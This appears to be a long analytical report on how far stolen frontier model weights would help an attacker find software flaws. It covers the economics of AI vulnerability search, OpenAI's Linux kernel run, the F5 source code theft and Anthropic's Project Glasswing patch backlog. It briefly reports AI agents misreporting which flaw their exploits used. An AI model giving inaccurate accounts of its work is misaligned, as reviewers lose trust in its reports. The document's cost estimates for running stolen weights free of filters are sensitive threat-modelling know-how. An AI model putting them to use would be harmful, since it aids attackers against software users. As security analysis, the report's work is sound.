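At eight successes per hundred, a searcher needs 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. At three per hundred, it takes 99 runs, which costs more but is still feasible. In this range, compute can make up for a weaker model, as Breunig would expect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's zero successes in 100 runs are harder to interpret. A model with a true success rate of almost 3% would find nothing in 100 runs about one time in twenty, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been nearly as able as its successor. It may also be unable to find the flaw at all, or may find it once in 10,000 runs. In that last case, a well-equipped state could do 30,000 runs and would probably find the flaw, while a defender who had stopped at 100 would believe the code was clean.

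The same doubt applies to Sanfilippo's example, because nobody can run a weak model forever to check. He gives a plausible explanation of why it would fail, based on one flaw and his own trials. Neither he nor Breunig had results from a long search of a large program.

### OpenAI searches the kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports a single run of a cybersecurity model over the Linux kernel. The model found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws at a cost of $1.2 million. It was not yet public at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled on 5 November.

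All 948 flaws allow local privilege escalation, meaning someone with an ordinary account on a computer can gain full control of it, known as root access. As Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out, such a flaw doesn't by itself let anyone break in from the internet. An intruder needs another way onto the machine first.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI divided the search among groups of agents, which are copies of the model that work on their own with tools. One group picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach. This came to 5,034 pieces with about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. Another group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third tried to trigger each flaw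 on an isolated machine, and after 30 hours had succeeded with 1,724. Other agents then attacked a standard desktop version of Linux with its normal protections on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gained root and another 291 that leaked information. Many of the root exploits used the same underlying flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct flaws.

The scan cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. That covers the model's use at OpenAI's prices but not the salaries of the researchers who built the system and checked its results. In an early run the agents claimed 200 root exploits, and reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root through a different zero-day from the one the agent was assigned. OpenAI needed to correct this, because a patch for the assigned flaw would have left the other one open. A thief could have ignored the difference, since either flaw gives root access.

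OpenAI sells the model it was testing, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* said the report reads like guerrilla marketing. But anyone who receives one of the bug reports can check it against the code. Because the kernel's source code is public, a thief with the same weights, a similar harness and enough chips could have run the same search without disclosing the results.

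#### Whether others had found the same flaws

OpenAI finished the run and its manual analysis ten days after starting. By then, kernel developers had patched 61 privilege escalation flaws, prepared patches for 43 more and begun discussing 299 in public. Press accounts disagree about whether these flaws are among OpenAI's 948. Help Net Security, TechRadar and ENTER.CO say they are, but Hackaday calls them "other" flaws, which would put them outside that count.

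They are probably among the 948. An outsider can seldom tell from a kernel fix whether the flaw would have given an attacker root. OpenAI could tell for the flaws it found because it had working exploits for them. Few others had such exploits. Google's kernelCTF, which pays for proven attacks on a hardened version of the kernel, had accepted only 26 zero-day exploits of this kind in all of 2026. It would be odd if developers had identified some 400 entirely separate flaws that give root in ten days. This argument rests on plausibility, though, and the three outlets that agree all took their figures from the same OpenAI report.

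If the numbers do overlap, kernel developers had fixed or were fixing 104 of the 948 flaws OpenAI found, or 11%, within ten days. Including flaws under discussion raises the share to 43%. A thief who had run the same scan would already have been losing exploits far faster than the 5.7% a year that Ablon and Bogart estimated for the stockpile they studied.

OpenAI may have caused some of this overlap itself. It had been reporting flaws to the developers, starting with the most serious, and public discussion of a flaw that OpenAI had just reported is not a rediscovery. But Infobae writes that the developers were making progress on their own, which suggests that at least some of the 61 fixes were for flaws other people had found. The figures therefore show considerable overlap in one of the world's most heavily searched programs, but they don't provide a reliable rate of rediscovery.

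The overlap can be tiny elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, an automated system that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used to search 3,915 open-source projects over two months. Only 85 of its 14,090 findings, or 0.6%, matched public records. The researchers haven't named any of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the findings. Comparing the findings with public records also misses bugs that others have found but not disclosed. Still, a low overlap is plausible because few people had probably searched most of these projects.

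### Which view the kernel run supports

The most useful evidence is a comparison with OpenAI's previous attempt. In July, according to ENTER.CO, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits for $513,690. In October, the newer model's scan cost 2.4 times as much and produced 5.7 times as many exploits, even though developers had spent the three months in between hardening the code. If GPT-5.6 Sol had received the October budget and kept producing exploits at the same cost, it would have reached about 390, so something other than the larger budget must account for the remaining 560 or so.

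A better model is the most likely explanation, and OpenAI titled one section of its report "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities". The comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because OpenAI may have improved its harness between the two runs and a dollar may buy fewer or more tokens of the newer model. It still supports Sanfilippo's expectation that a better model would matter more than a bigger budget.

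But his other claim, that the search eventually stops finding new flaws, is the one that matters when two parties hold the same model, and the kernel run doesn't test it. To test it, OpenAI would have to run the same model over the same 2.8 million lines again. If the second run found mostly the same 948 flaws, that model would have few left to find. If it found several hundred new ones, defenders who had fixed all 948 would still be exposed to a thief with the same weights. OpenAI's comparison changes both the model and the budget, so it can't show which outcome would occur.

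A smaller case shows that a defender can fix every bug one search reports and still have hundreds of findable flaws left. The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for taking programs apart, writes under the name pancake. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes getting early access to OpenAI's security tools and fixing all the bugs they had found. In October the maintainer signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, which sent 372 more reports two weeks later. The maintainer spotted no false positives among them and gave much of the credit to Anthropic's harness. The model and the harness were both new, so this case doesn't separate their effects either.

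One hopeful sign for the kernel came on 8 November, when Linus Torvalds wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which ITPro quotes him as saying "sounds lovely if true". Sanfilippo's view predicts that the number of reports will fall once defenders have used up what current models can find. But OpenAI was still sending out its October finds in stages, so the flow of reports was a poor guide to how many flaws were left to find.

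Prices suggest that the supply was far from exhausted. Two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. At those prices, OpenAI values its 948 at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, though the total means little because nobody could sell that many without the price collapsing. By Breunig's standard, defenders should keep searching until the next flaw costs more to find than an attacker would pay for it, and in October 2026 the average cost was $1,280, about a sixteenth of the lower prize. Breunig therefore describes the kernel's present situation fairly well, even if Sanfilippo is right about how the search ends.

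### What a thief could afford

The sums in these tests are small by the standards of a state.

| Work | Cost of computing | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview attacks The Last Ones ten times | $125,000 | 3 takeovers | about $42,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol searches the kernel, July | $513,690 | 166 root exploits | about $3,100 |
| OpenAI's newer model searches the kernel, October | $1,213,430 | 948 root exploits | about $1,280 |
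| OpenAI's system attacks a hardened kernel | $32,936 | 21 root exploits | about $1,570 |

The last row comes from a 112-hour test on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF system, which exposes less code to attackers. Each exploit cost only slightly more there, but OpenAI stopped at 21 exploits, and the cost of each would rise if few flaws were left.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports similar costs for Anthropic's model. Mythos turned a known kernel flaw into a root exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. Finding a new flaw worth acting on cost a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it would be serious. The attacker also needs less expertise. Anthropic says engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

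These are the prices customers pay, but a thief pays for chips and electricity instead. Infobae reports that OpenAI regards its figures as an upper limit. Token prices also vary widely. Breunig's estimate works out to $125 per million tokens, and RAND's older estimate to less than $5.

#### How many chips

Developers keep the size of their frontier models secret, so any estimate of the hardware a thief would need is rough. If the stolen model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes one byte, the weights fill a terabyte of memory. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone take up 13 chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold them, with some room for the text the model is working on.

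At Breunig's price, the money spent on the October kernel run would have bought roughly ten billion tokens. If the two servers handled 5,000 tokens a second between them, they would take 23 days to process that many. To finish in about 30 hours, as OpenAI's agents did, the thief would need nearly 300 chips. All of these inputs are guesses and could be off by a factor of several. If the model ran ten times slower, the thief would need 160 chips to finish in 23 days.

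A state that can't buy chips freely could still manage even the pessimistic version. Banerjee doubted that Russia could sell a stolen model to the public, which takes enough chips to answer millions of people at once. A spy agency that wants a few hundred exploits a month needs a small fraction of those chips. A shortage would hurt it more if it wanted to search every important program in the world or run thousands of attacks at the same time.

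*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* is more reassuring. It argues that if frontier models are very expensive to run, terrorists who steal one will struggle to get much out of it, and that between states, the one with more chips and power may outcompete the other. The argument about terrorists holds for a large campaign, but it is less reassuring if a group needs only one exploit and can wait a few weeks for two servers to find it. The argument about states assumes, as Breunig does, that more searching keeps finding more flaws. If Sanfilippo is right, a state with few chips finds the same flaws more slowly.

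#### One target or all of them

A thief can also need less compute because one way in may be enough. OpenAI's agents examined 5,034 pieces of the kernel and found about one exploitable flaw for every five pieces. A thief who searched 100 pieces with average luck, at OpenAI's average cost, would spend about $24,000 and get 19 root exploits. The defenders don't know which 100 pieces the thief chose, so they have to search all 5,034, at fifty times the cost.

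The kernel is only one of the programs on a company's network, which also runs browsers, mail servers, databases and the company's own software. A thief can choose whichever program has had the least attention. The defenders would have to pay to search everything on the network.

Two things reduce this disadvantage. First, defenders can share the cost of securing software they all use, which Breunig gives as a reason to rely on open-source programs, whereas rival attackers who keep their finds secret each have to pay for the same search. Second, a thief with a root exploit for the kernel still has to get onto the machine, and defenders can isolate valuable systems so that control of one computer doesn't lead to the others, as OpenAI recommended after its run. OpenAI also warned that for the near and medium term, anyone running an out-of-date system should treat an ordinary account as equivalent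 to root if the attacker is well funded.

#### Stolen computing

Criminals can reduce their own costs further by charging their AI use to someone else. The attacker mentioned earlier used stolen keys to call AI models and ran up charges equal to about four-fifths of the cost of OpenAI's October search.

But a stolen key can't run stolen weights. The thief would have to break into computers with enough AI chips and copy the weights onto them. The owner might notice the load and shut the machines down, or find the weights and hand them to investigators. A state that had stolen a frontier model would be very unlikely to risk this just to save the price of a few servers. Stolen keys are more useful to criminals who have no weights and can make do with a commercially available model.

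Defenders can't bill strangers for their searches, but AI developers can give defenders free computing. OpenAI paid for the kernel search with credits for its own service, so the search cost OpenAI only what it spent running the model, probably well below $1.2 million. Anthropic charged the radare2 maintainer nothing. A thief who relies on a few hundred chips may therefore face defenders who pay almost nothing for computing, as long as a developer considers their software important enough to search.

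## Source code: the theft from F5

A thief could repeat OpenAI's search because the Linux kernel's source code is public. But companies don't publish the source code for much of the software they sell or run, so a thief with the same model usually has less information about the software than its owner does.

### What a compiled program leaves out

Source code contains names that show what each part is for and comments that explain odd decisions. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a customer installs. The binary has no comments, and makers often strip out the names too. Reverse engineering, which means working back from a binary to something readable, has long been slow, specialist work.

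A flaw in the source code is normally also in the binary, so a model with unlimited compute could find it with or without the source. Hiding the source of a product that customers install therefore makes each flaw harder to find, but not impossible. A service that runs only on its owner's servers is better protected, because the thief has no binary to study and has to test the service by sending requests that the owner can see.

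The owner also has material that explains the source. Design documents describe what the program should do, and a record of old bugs shows where its programmers tend to make mistakes. The version history dates every line, which helps because new code has the most bugs. The owner can also use the build system, which assembles the program from its source, to rebuild the product with extra checks that catch memory errors as they happen. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using such a checker on FFmpeg, an open-source video library, where it had not yet produced a false alarm. An outsider with only a binary can't rebuild it this way and has to spend more effort separating real flaws from wrong guesses.

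### What the intruder took

F5 is a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products often sit at the edge of a customer's network, where they direct traffic and control who may log in. Users include banks and government agencies. On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that intruders had broken into its own systems. It waited until 15 October to tell the public because the US Department of Justice had asked for a delay, according to The Hacker News (2025).

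F5 told investors that the intruder had "long-term, persistent access" to the network where it develops BIG-IP and to the platform where its engineers keep their notes. The intruder copied part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. F5 blamed a nation state without naming it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the intrusion has since been attributed to a China-based espionage group.

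Most of the flaws in the stolen files would only let an attacker crash a device (denial of service), according to Arctic Wolf's *F5 BIG-IP Source Code Containing Undisclosed Vulnerabilities Stolen by Nation-State Threat Actor*. F5 had rated none of them critical and believed none would let an attacker run programs on the device from a distance (remote code execution).

CISA issued an emergency directive on the day of the announcement, warning that the source code could give the intruder a "technical advantage" (quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025). The deadlines for federal agencies to install updates were 22 and 31 October, and more than 260,000 BIG-IP systems were exposed to the internet, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’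 Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025).

A week later, F5 reported 24,000 downloads of the repaired versions in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025). That doesn't show what share of the 260,000 had been repaired, because one download may serve many devices or none. F5 had seen no attacks using the stolen flaws. Two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, had found no sign that the intruder altered the source code or the build system. Such a change could have put a new flaw into every customer's next update.

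The theft from F5 resembles a theft of model weights, although the intruder took code and notes. A capable state-linked group stayed in F5's development network for a long time and copied files that F5 depended on keeping private. The intruder can now read what F5's engineers read for the portions of BIG-IP that it copied. A state that can steal a model from an AI company can probably steal source code from an ordinary software company, so defenders can't assume that a thief of weights will have only binaries.

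### A flaw rated too low

One of the flaws F5 disclosed in October was in the part of BIG-IP that controls access. F5 first classified it as denial of service, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and released a fix. In March 2026 F5 reclassified it as remote code execution and raised the score to 9.8, according to NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager*. Attackers were already using it. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 March and set a deadline of 30 March for addressing it, according to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database.

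In early April, ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reported a count by the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines. If ThaiCERT is right that all 14,000 were still vulnerable, their operators had gone nearly six months without installing the fix. Some may have thought a flaw that only crashes a device could wait.

Beazley Security (2026) wrote that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data" to develop the exploit. This is plausible, but anyone could study the October fix, so an attacker didn't need F5's private notes. To link the attacks to the theft, investigators would have to show that this flaw was in the stolen files and that the attackers had those files.

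Whoever carried out the attacks, F5 had misrated the flaw and took more than five months to recognise what it could do, even with the source code and all its own records. Access to source code makes a flaw easier to find, but someone still has to work out how serious it is. A thief with a list of supposedly minor flaws therefore has a good reason to ask a model to recheck each one.

### A list of unfixed flaws

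A stolen list of flaws doesn't save a thief much computing. F5's October update fixed 44 flaws, by Lowenstein Sandler's count. At the average price per flaw in OpenAI's October kernel run, a thief could find 44 for about $56,000. BIG-IP would probably cost more to search than the kernel, but a state could afford several times that sum.

The list is valuable because it is ready to use. F5's engineers had already confirmed the flaws, and customers couldn't get fixes for those still on the list until F5 released them. The October update came 67 days after the break-in was discovered. A thief who starts with only a model may search for weeks without knowing what will turn up.

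A thief who also has a model can turn the list into exploits. At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, tried to write an exploit for each, and succeeded with more than half. Mythos could read the kernel's source code, just as F5's intruder could read the parts of BIG-IP's source it stole.

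The thief can also learn from the list which flaws the defenders have found. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, the thief found 72 and the defenders had also found 60 of them, but the thief couldn't tell which. With the defenders' list, the thief could use those 60 before the fixes arrived and save the other 12 for later.

The list is therefore probably worth more than the model on the day of the theft. But it loses value as operators install the fixes, and a model can keep finding flaws that are not on the list.

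### How much a model loses without the source

An older paper, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate by the software researchers Norman Fenton and Martin Neil that bugs in mature systems are three to five times harder to find without the source code. Anderson calls this factor λ (lambda). By that estimate, a thief without the source needs three to five times more compute to find the same flaws than one who has it.

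If new finds decline as k/t, with k set at 100 and equal compute on both sides, a thief would find 69 flaws that the defenders had missed with access to the source, and between 18 and 29 without it. Keeping the source secret therefore helps the defenders, but searching would still be profitable. Even if OpenAI's average cost of $1,280 per kernel exploit rose fivefold to $6,400, it would be less than a third of the $20,000 that Pwn2Own paid for one.

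The estimate dates from 1999 and describes human testers. A language model may do better or worse without source code than they did. Carlini and colleagues describe using Mythos on closed-source software. The model first reconstructed plausible source code from a binary stripped of its names. They then gave it both the reconstruction and the original binary and asked it to find flaws and check them against the binary. They repeated this many times, as they had with open-source programs.

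The method worked on closed browsers and operating systems. The results included ways to crash servers remotely, take over smartphones and gain full control of desktop computers from an ordinary account. The team worked offline, so a thief could do the same without the maker noticing. But the report doesn't give the number of flaws or the success rate for the closed software, and outsiders couldn't check the flaws because none had a public fix at the time. For OpenBSD, whose source is public, the same report says a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. A matching figure for a closed system would show how much the lack of source code adds to the cost of finding flaws.

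#### XBOW's test with and without source

A more direct comparison comes from XBOW, which sells automated security tests of live websites. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark made from open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. The model passes a case only if it demonstrates a working attack on the running site within 80 actions.

Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 when neither had the source code, and 55% fewer when both had it. These percentages imply a minimum for how much the source helped Mythos. Suppose Opus missed 100 flaws without the source, so that Mythos missed 58. If the source didn't help Opus at all, Opus would still miss 100 with it, and Mythos would miss 45. The source would then have cut the number of flaws Mythos missed by 22%. If the source did help Opus, it cut Mythos's number by more than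 22%.

The advantage of having source code could be larger for private software. These applications are open source, so Mythos may have been trained on some of their code and may have had some knowledge of it even when XBOW withheld it.

XBOW also tried giving Mythos the source code without access to the running site. Losing the site hurt its results more than losing the source code did, even though every flaw in the benchmark could be found from the code alone. Mythos did best when it had both. XBOW has a commercial interest in this result, but the result is plausible because the model can check whether an attack works on a running program. Ziegler adds that many real flaws come from how an operator configures a program or combines it with others, which the source code doesn't show.

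This result is encouraging for a thief when the target is a product like BIG-IP, because anyone who can get a copy can run it privately and attack it as often as they like without the owner seeing. The thief then lacks only the source code. If the target is a company's own web service, the thief has neither the source code nor a private copy, while the owner can give the model the source code and a test copy.

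### When both sides read the same code

Open-source software gives attackers and defenders the same access to the code. People have long disagreed about which side this helps. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that under ideal conditions it helps both equally.

By the k/t rule, if k is 100 and the defenders have spent 10,000 hours testing an open program and fixing what they found, an attacker can expect to find a new flaw after about 100 hours. If the attacker had to work without the source and λ were five, it would take about 500 hours. But if the defenders had also worked without the source all along, their 10,000 hours would have found only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with it. More of the easier flaws would remain, so the two effects of λ would cancel and the attacker would again need about 100 hours.

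When both sides have an equal model, closing the code to everyone is like dividing both compute budgets by the same number, and under the k/t rule only their ratio matters. A private company differs because its own staff can read the source, but Anderson thought this made little difference. Dozens of employees might test a product with the source, but tens of thousands of outsiders would then test it without. Even if λ were 100, he expected the outsiders' work to far exceed the employees'. For example, 50 employees would do as much as 5,000 outsiders, a tenth of the work of 50,000.

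AI weakens this part of his argument. A company can now run thousands of copies of a model on its own source code, so it no longer has to rely on outsiders for most of its testing. Keeping the code private should therefore be a bigger advantage than it was in 2002, as long as the company does this testing and nobody steals the code.

#### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's result requires many independent flaws, testers who find them at random, and defenders who fix each one as soon as they find it. He expected real systems to depart from these conditions in ways that would determine whether openness helped in a particular case.

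Slow repairs are the most important departure for a contest over a shared model. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. He also says he gave one company nine months' notice of a flaw, and its departments spent that time arguing about whose fault it was. In his experience, makers of closed security products often kept quiet about bugs until bad publicity forced them to act. Outsiders can't repair a closed product, so its users have to wait for the maker to do it.

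Closed code can also go unexamined for years and then fail quickly once outsiders study it. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the payment industry took an interest in. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and by Anderson's account the technology became largely ineffective. A thief who obtains private source code may similarly find easily spotted flaws that public scrutiny would have exposed years earlier.

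One weakness of open source is that some components get very little attention. Anderson's example is the software that connects smartcards to Linux. Volunteers mostly fix failures that annoy them, so they are unlikely to study this software as closely as an enemy government might. He also gives the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's reply, that a large enough community includes people willing to do almost any job for very little. AI models strengthen this reply when the job is searching for flaws, because they can search code that volunteers find boring, though somebody still has to pay for the search.

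### Sharing the cost of open source

After attacks on two widely used open-source packages, some programmers proposed having AI write replacements for the outside code they depended on. Breunig disagreed in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, arguing that if the companies that use a shared library all spend tokens on securing it, it will probably be safer than anything one of them could secure alone. If a thousand companies each contributed $1,000, they could pay for most of a search as large as OpenAI's October scan of the kernel, while a company that wrote its own replacement would have only $1,000 to search it.

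Breunig concedes that a flaw in a popular library is worth more to attackers, who will spend more to find it. If security is a spending contest, as he argues, this could cancel the benefit of pooling. When a library has a thousand times as many users, an exploit may be worth a thousand times as much, and attackers' budgets may grow as fast as the shared fund. Pooling works better if Sanfilippo is right that a model eventually finds every flaw it can. The cost of reaching that point depends on the code, not on how many companies use it, so each additional contributor reduces what the others have to pay.

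Companies may also leave others to pay. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who found that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, people contribute less than would be best for the group. Security still improves as more people take part, so even an underfunded pool is better than none.

The harder problem is that tokens help find flaws, but volunteers often have to check and merge the fixes. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found. Some of the delay came from Anthropic checking flaws before it reported them. But more money for finding flaws wouldn't give the maintainers more time. Anderson thought a paid team might be easier to coordinate in the long run, once the excitement of a new project had worn off. Companies that depend on a library could therefore lend it engineers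 as well as give it tokens.

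## Head start and labour: seven months of Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders time and tokens when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. Selected organisations could search their software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview while almost nobody else had a model as good. Nobody has disclosed a theft of the weights, so the project provides evidence only about how many flaws defenders can find and fix before an attacker has an equal model.

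### How long the head start lasted

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model. They could search their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost. After the free period, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

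In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from more than 15 countries, included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

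At least one rival caught up sooner. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the 166 kernel root exploits described earlier, and it did about as well as the newer version of Mythos Preview on the simulated company network The Last Ones. The head start over other laboratories therefore lasted about three months from the launch.

Anthropic worried that a rival would release such a model without safeguards; OpenAI having one did not by itself help attackers. Anthropic restricted access to its own successors to Mythos Preview in several ways. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code but received only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)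 reports a test of the filters on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks. The filters blocked an ordinary customer at the first prompt on every task and blocked a team with the lowest of the three levels of access on 46. At the next level they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without filters.

Such barriers can prolong the head start over criminals who rent a model, but not over a thief, who runs the weights without the filters. That head start ends on the day of the theft. Anthropic had been searching open-source software with an early version of Mythos Preview since February, according to a copy of the dashboard text that Anthropic (2026) published in May. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before the launch. If someone had copied the weights on 7 April, the day the Discord group got in, Anthropic would have had a lead of about two months and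 its partners only weeks.

### From candidate to patch

Besides lending the model to partners, Anthropic searches open-source software itself, and by May it had covered more than 1,000 projects. It publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). A candidate is a possible flaw that the model has reported but no person has looked at yet.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
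|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people have reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without reviewing them first, so the rows do not form a simple funnel. In November these unreviewed findings made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. That left roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had checked.

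Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives more detail on the serious flaws. The model had rated 6,202 of its candidates as high or critical severity, and the 1,752 that reviewers checked came from that group. The reviewers confirmed that 1,094 of these, or 62%, were real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

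Maintainers evidently worked on the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 14% of the 530 serious ones and about 2% of the other 1,066.

But the backlog grew between the two dates, as Anthropic's models added 14,947 candidates and maintainers released 532 patches, or 28 new candidates for every patch. If maintainers kept fixing about three flaws a day, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 unfixed flaws that Anthropic had reported.

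#### The partners' totals

Much larger numbers also circulate, but they count flaws found outside the open-source search in the table. In May Anthropic wrote that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their first month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

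In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from partners between April and July. That total covers flaws of every severity, and the programme had grown to about 200 organisations, so it does not mean that the rate of serious finds rose thirteenfold. The open-source search had added another 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic called that an undercount because only some partners had answered its survey, and expected the real impact to be at least five times higher. Five times 33,000 is more than all the flaws it had counted as verified, so Anthropic must have assumed that partners had many finds they had not yet reported.

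Outsiders can't check the partners' totals because the flaws are in private code or haven't been disclosed. The Hacker News also doesn't report how many were fixed, so the 129,000 figure counts only flaws found.

### Why fixing is slower than finding

Candidate flaws wait in a queue before any maintainer hears about them. One of six outside security firms reproduces each candidate that Anthropic sends for review and judges how serious it is. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. In May, another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by early October.

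Some of the work is wasted on bugs that have already been found. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of others. Some findings also repeat other people's work. In June VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

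Then the maintainers have to act, and many are volunteers. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of people, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that have already been patched, so it may make patching look faster than it is.

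The work continues after a patch is released, because companies often test each update to make sure it doesn't break their other software. Security experts have warned that Microsoft's recent updates put extra strain on the people who do this testing, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The delay before companies install a fix gives attackers still more time.

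### Companies that repair their own code

A company with paid engineers can skip several of these steps. Its engineers don't have to write a report to persuade a stranger, and those who confirm the flaw can change the code the same day. In May Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source projects in the table. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who owns the code. But the comparison is loose, because Anthropic gave no severity ratings for the 2,100 flaws, and many may be trivial.

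Microsoft, one of the original partners, provides the longest public series of monthly figures. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026), a Chinese report based on the technology site BleepingComputer, gives the number of flaws Microsoft fixed each month. It rose from 165 in April 2026 to 206 in June, with a dip to 137 in May, then jumped to 622 in July, 974 in September and 1,411 in October. In November it was 1,235, compared with 63 in November 2025. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a November 2026 count of 1,093, which excludes flaws in the Edge browser.

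Microsoft credits AI in general for the increase, so we can't say how much of it comes from Mythos. Microsoft had early access to Mythos by April and employs as many engineers as anyone, but its monthly fixes didn't triple until July. A thief who copied the model at the launch would have had about three months to use it before Microsoft began releasing fixes in large numbers.

More fixes also give customers more to install. Tyler Reguly, who leads research at the security company Fortra, told Krebs on Security in October that only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities so far that year, and that security teams should deal with those first. This is good advice against attacks that someone has noticed, but it offers less protection against a thief with private zero-days, because CISA can't list a flaw until someone discovers that an attacker is using it.

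### What curl received

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, have written unusually openly about the security reports they receive. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected to get access to Mythos Preview in the spring through a Linux Foundation programme. The paperwork took so long that someone who already had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026) reports that the scan produced five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were documented limits of the software that had been wrongly reported as flaws.

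Stenberg concluded that much of the excitement about Mythos was marketing. He also noted that earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest bugs were gone. For the same reason, a thief who copied Mythos that spring and used it to search curl for bugs would probably have found little.

But Anthropic later found and reported a high-severity flaw in curl, which persuaded the team to enrol in the company's new scanning service (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, November 14, 2026*). Stenberg doesn't say there whether the flaw was already in the code in May. If it was, one scan with a frontier model was not enough to find all of curl's serious flaws.

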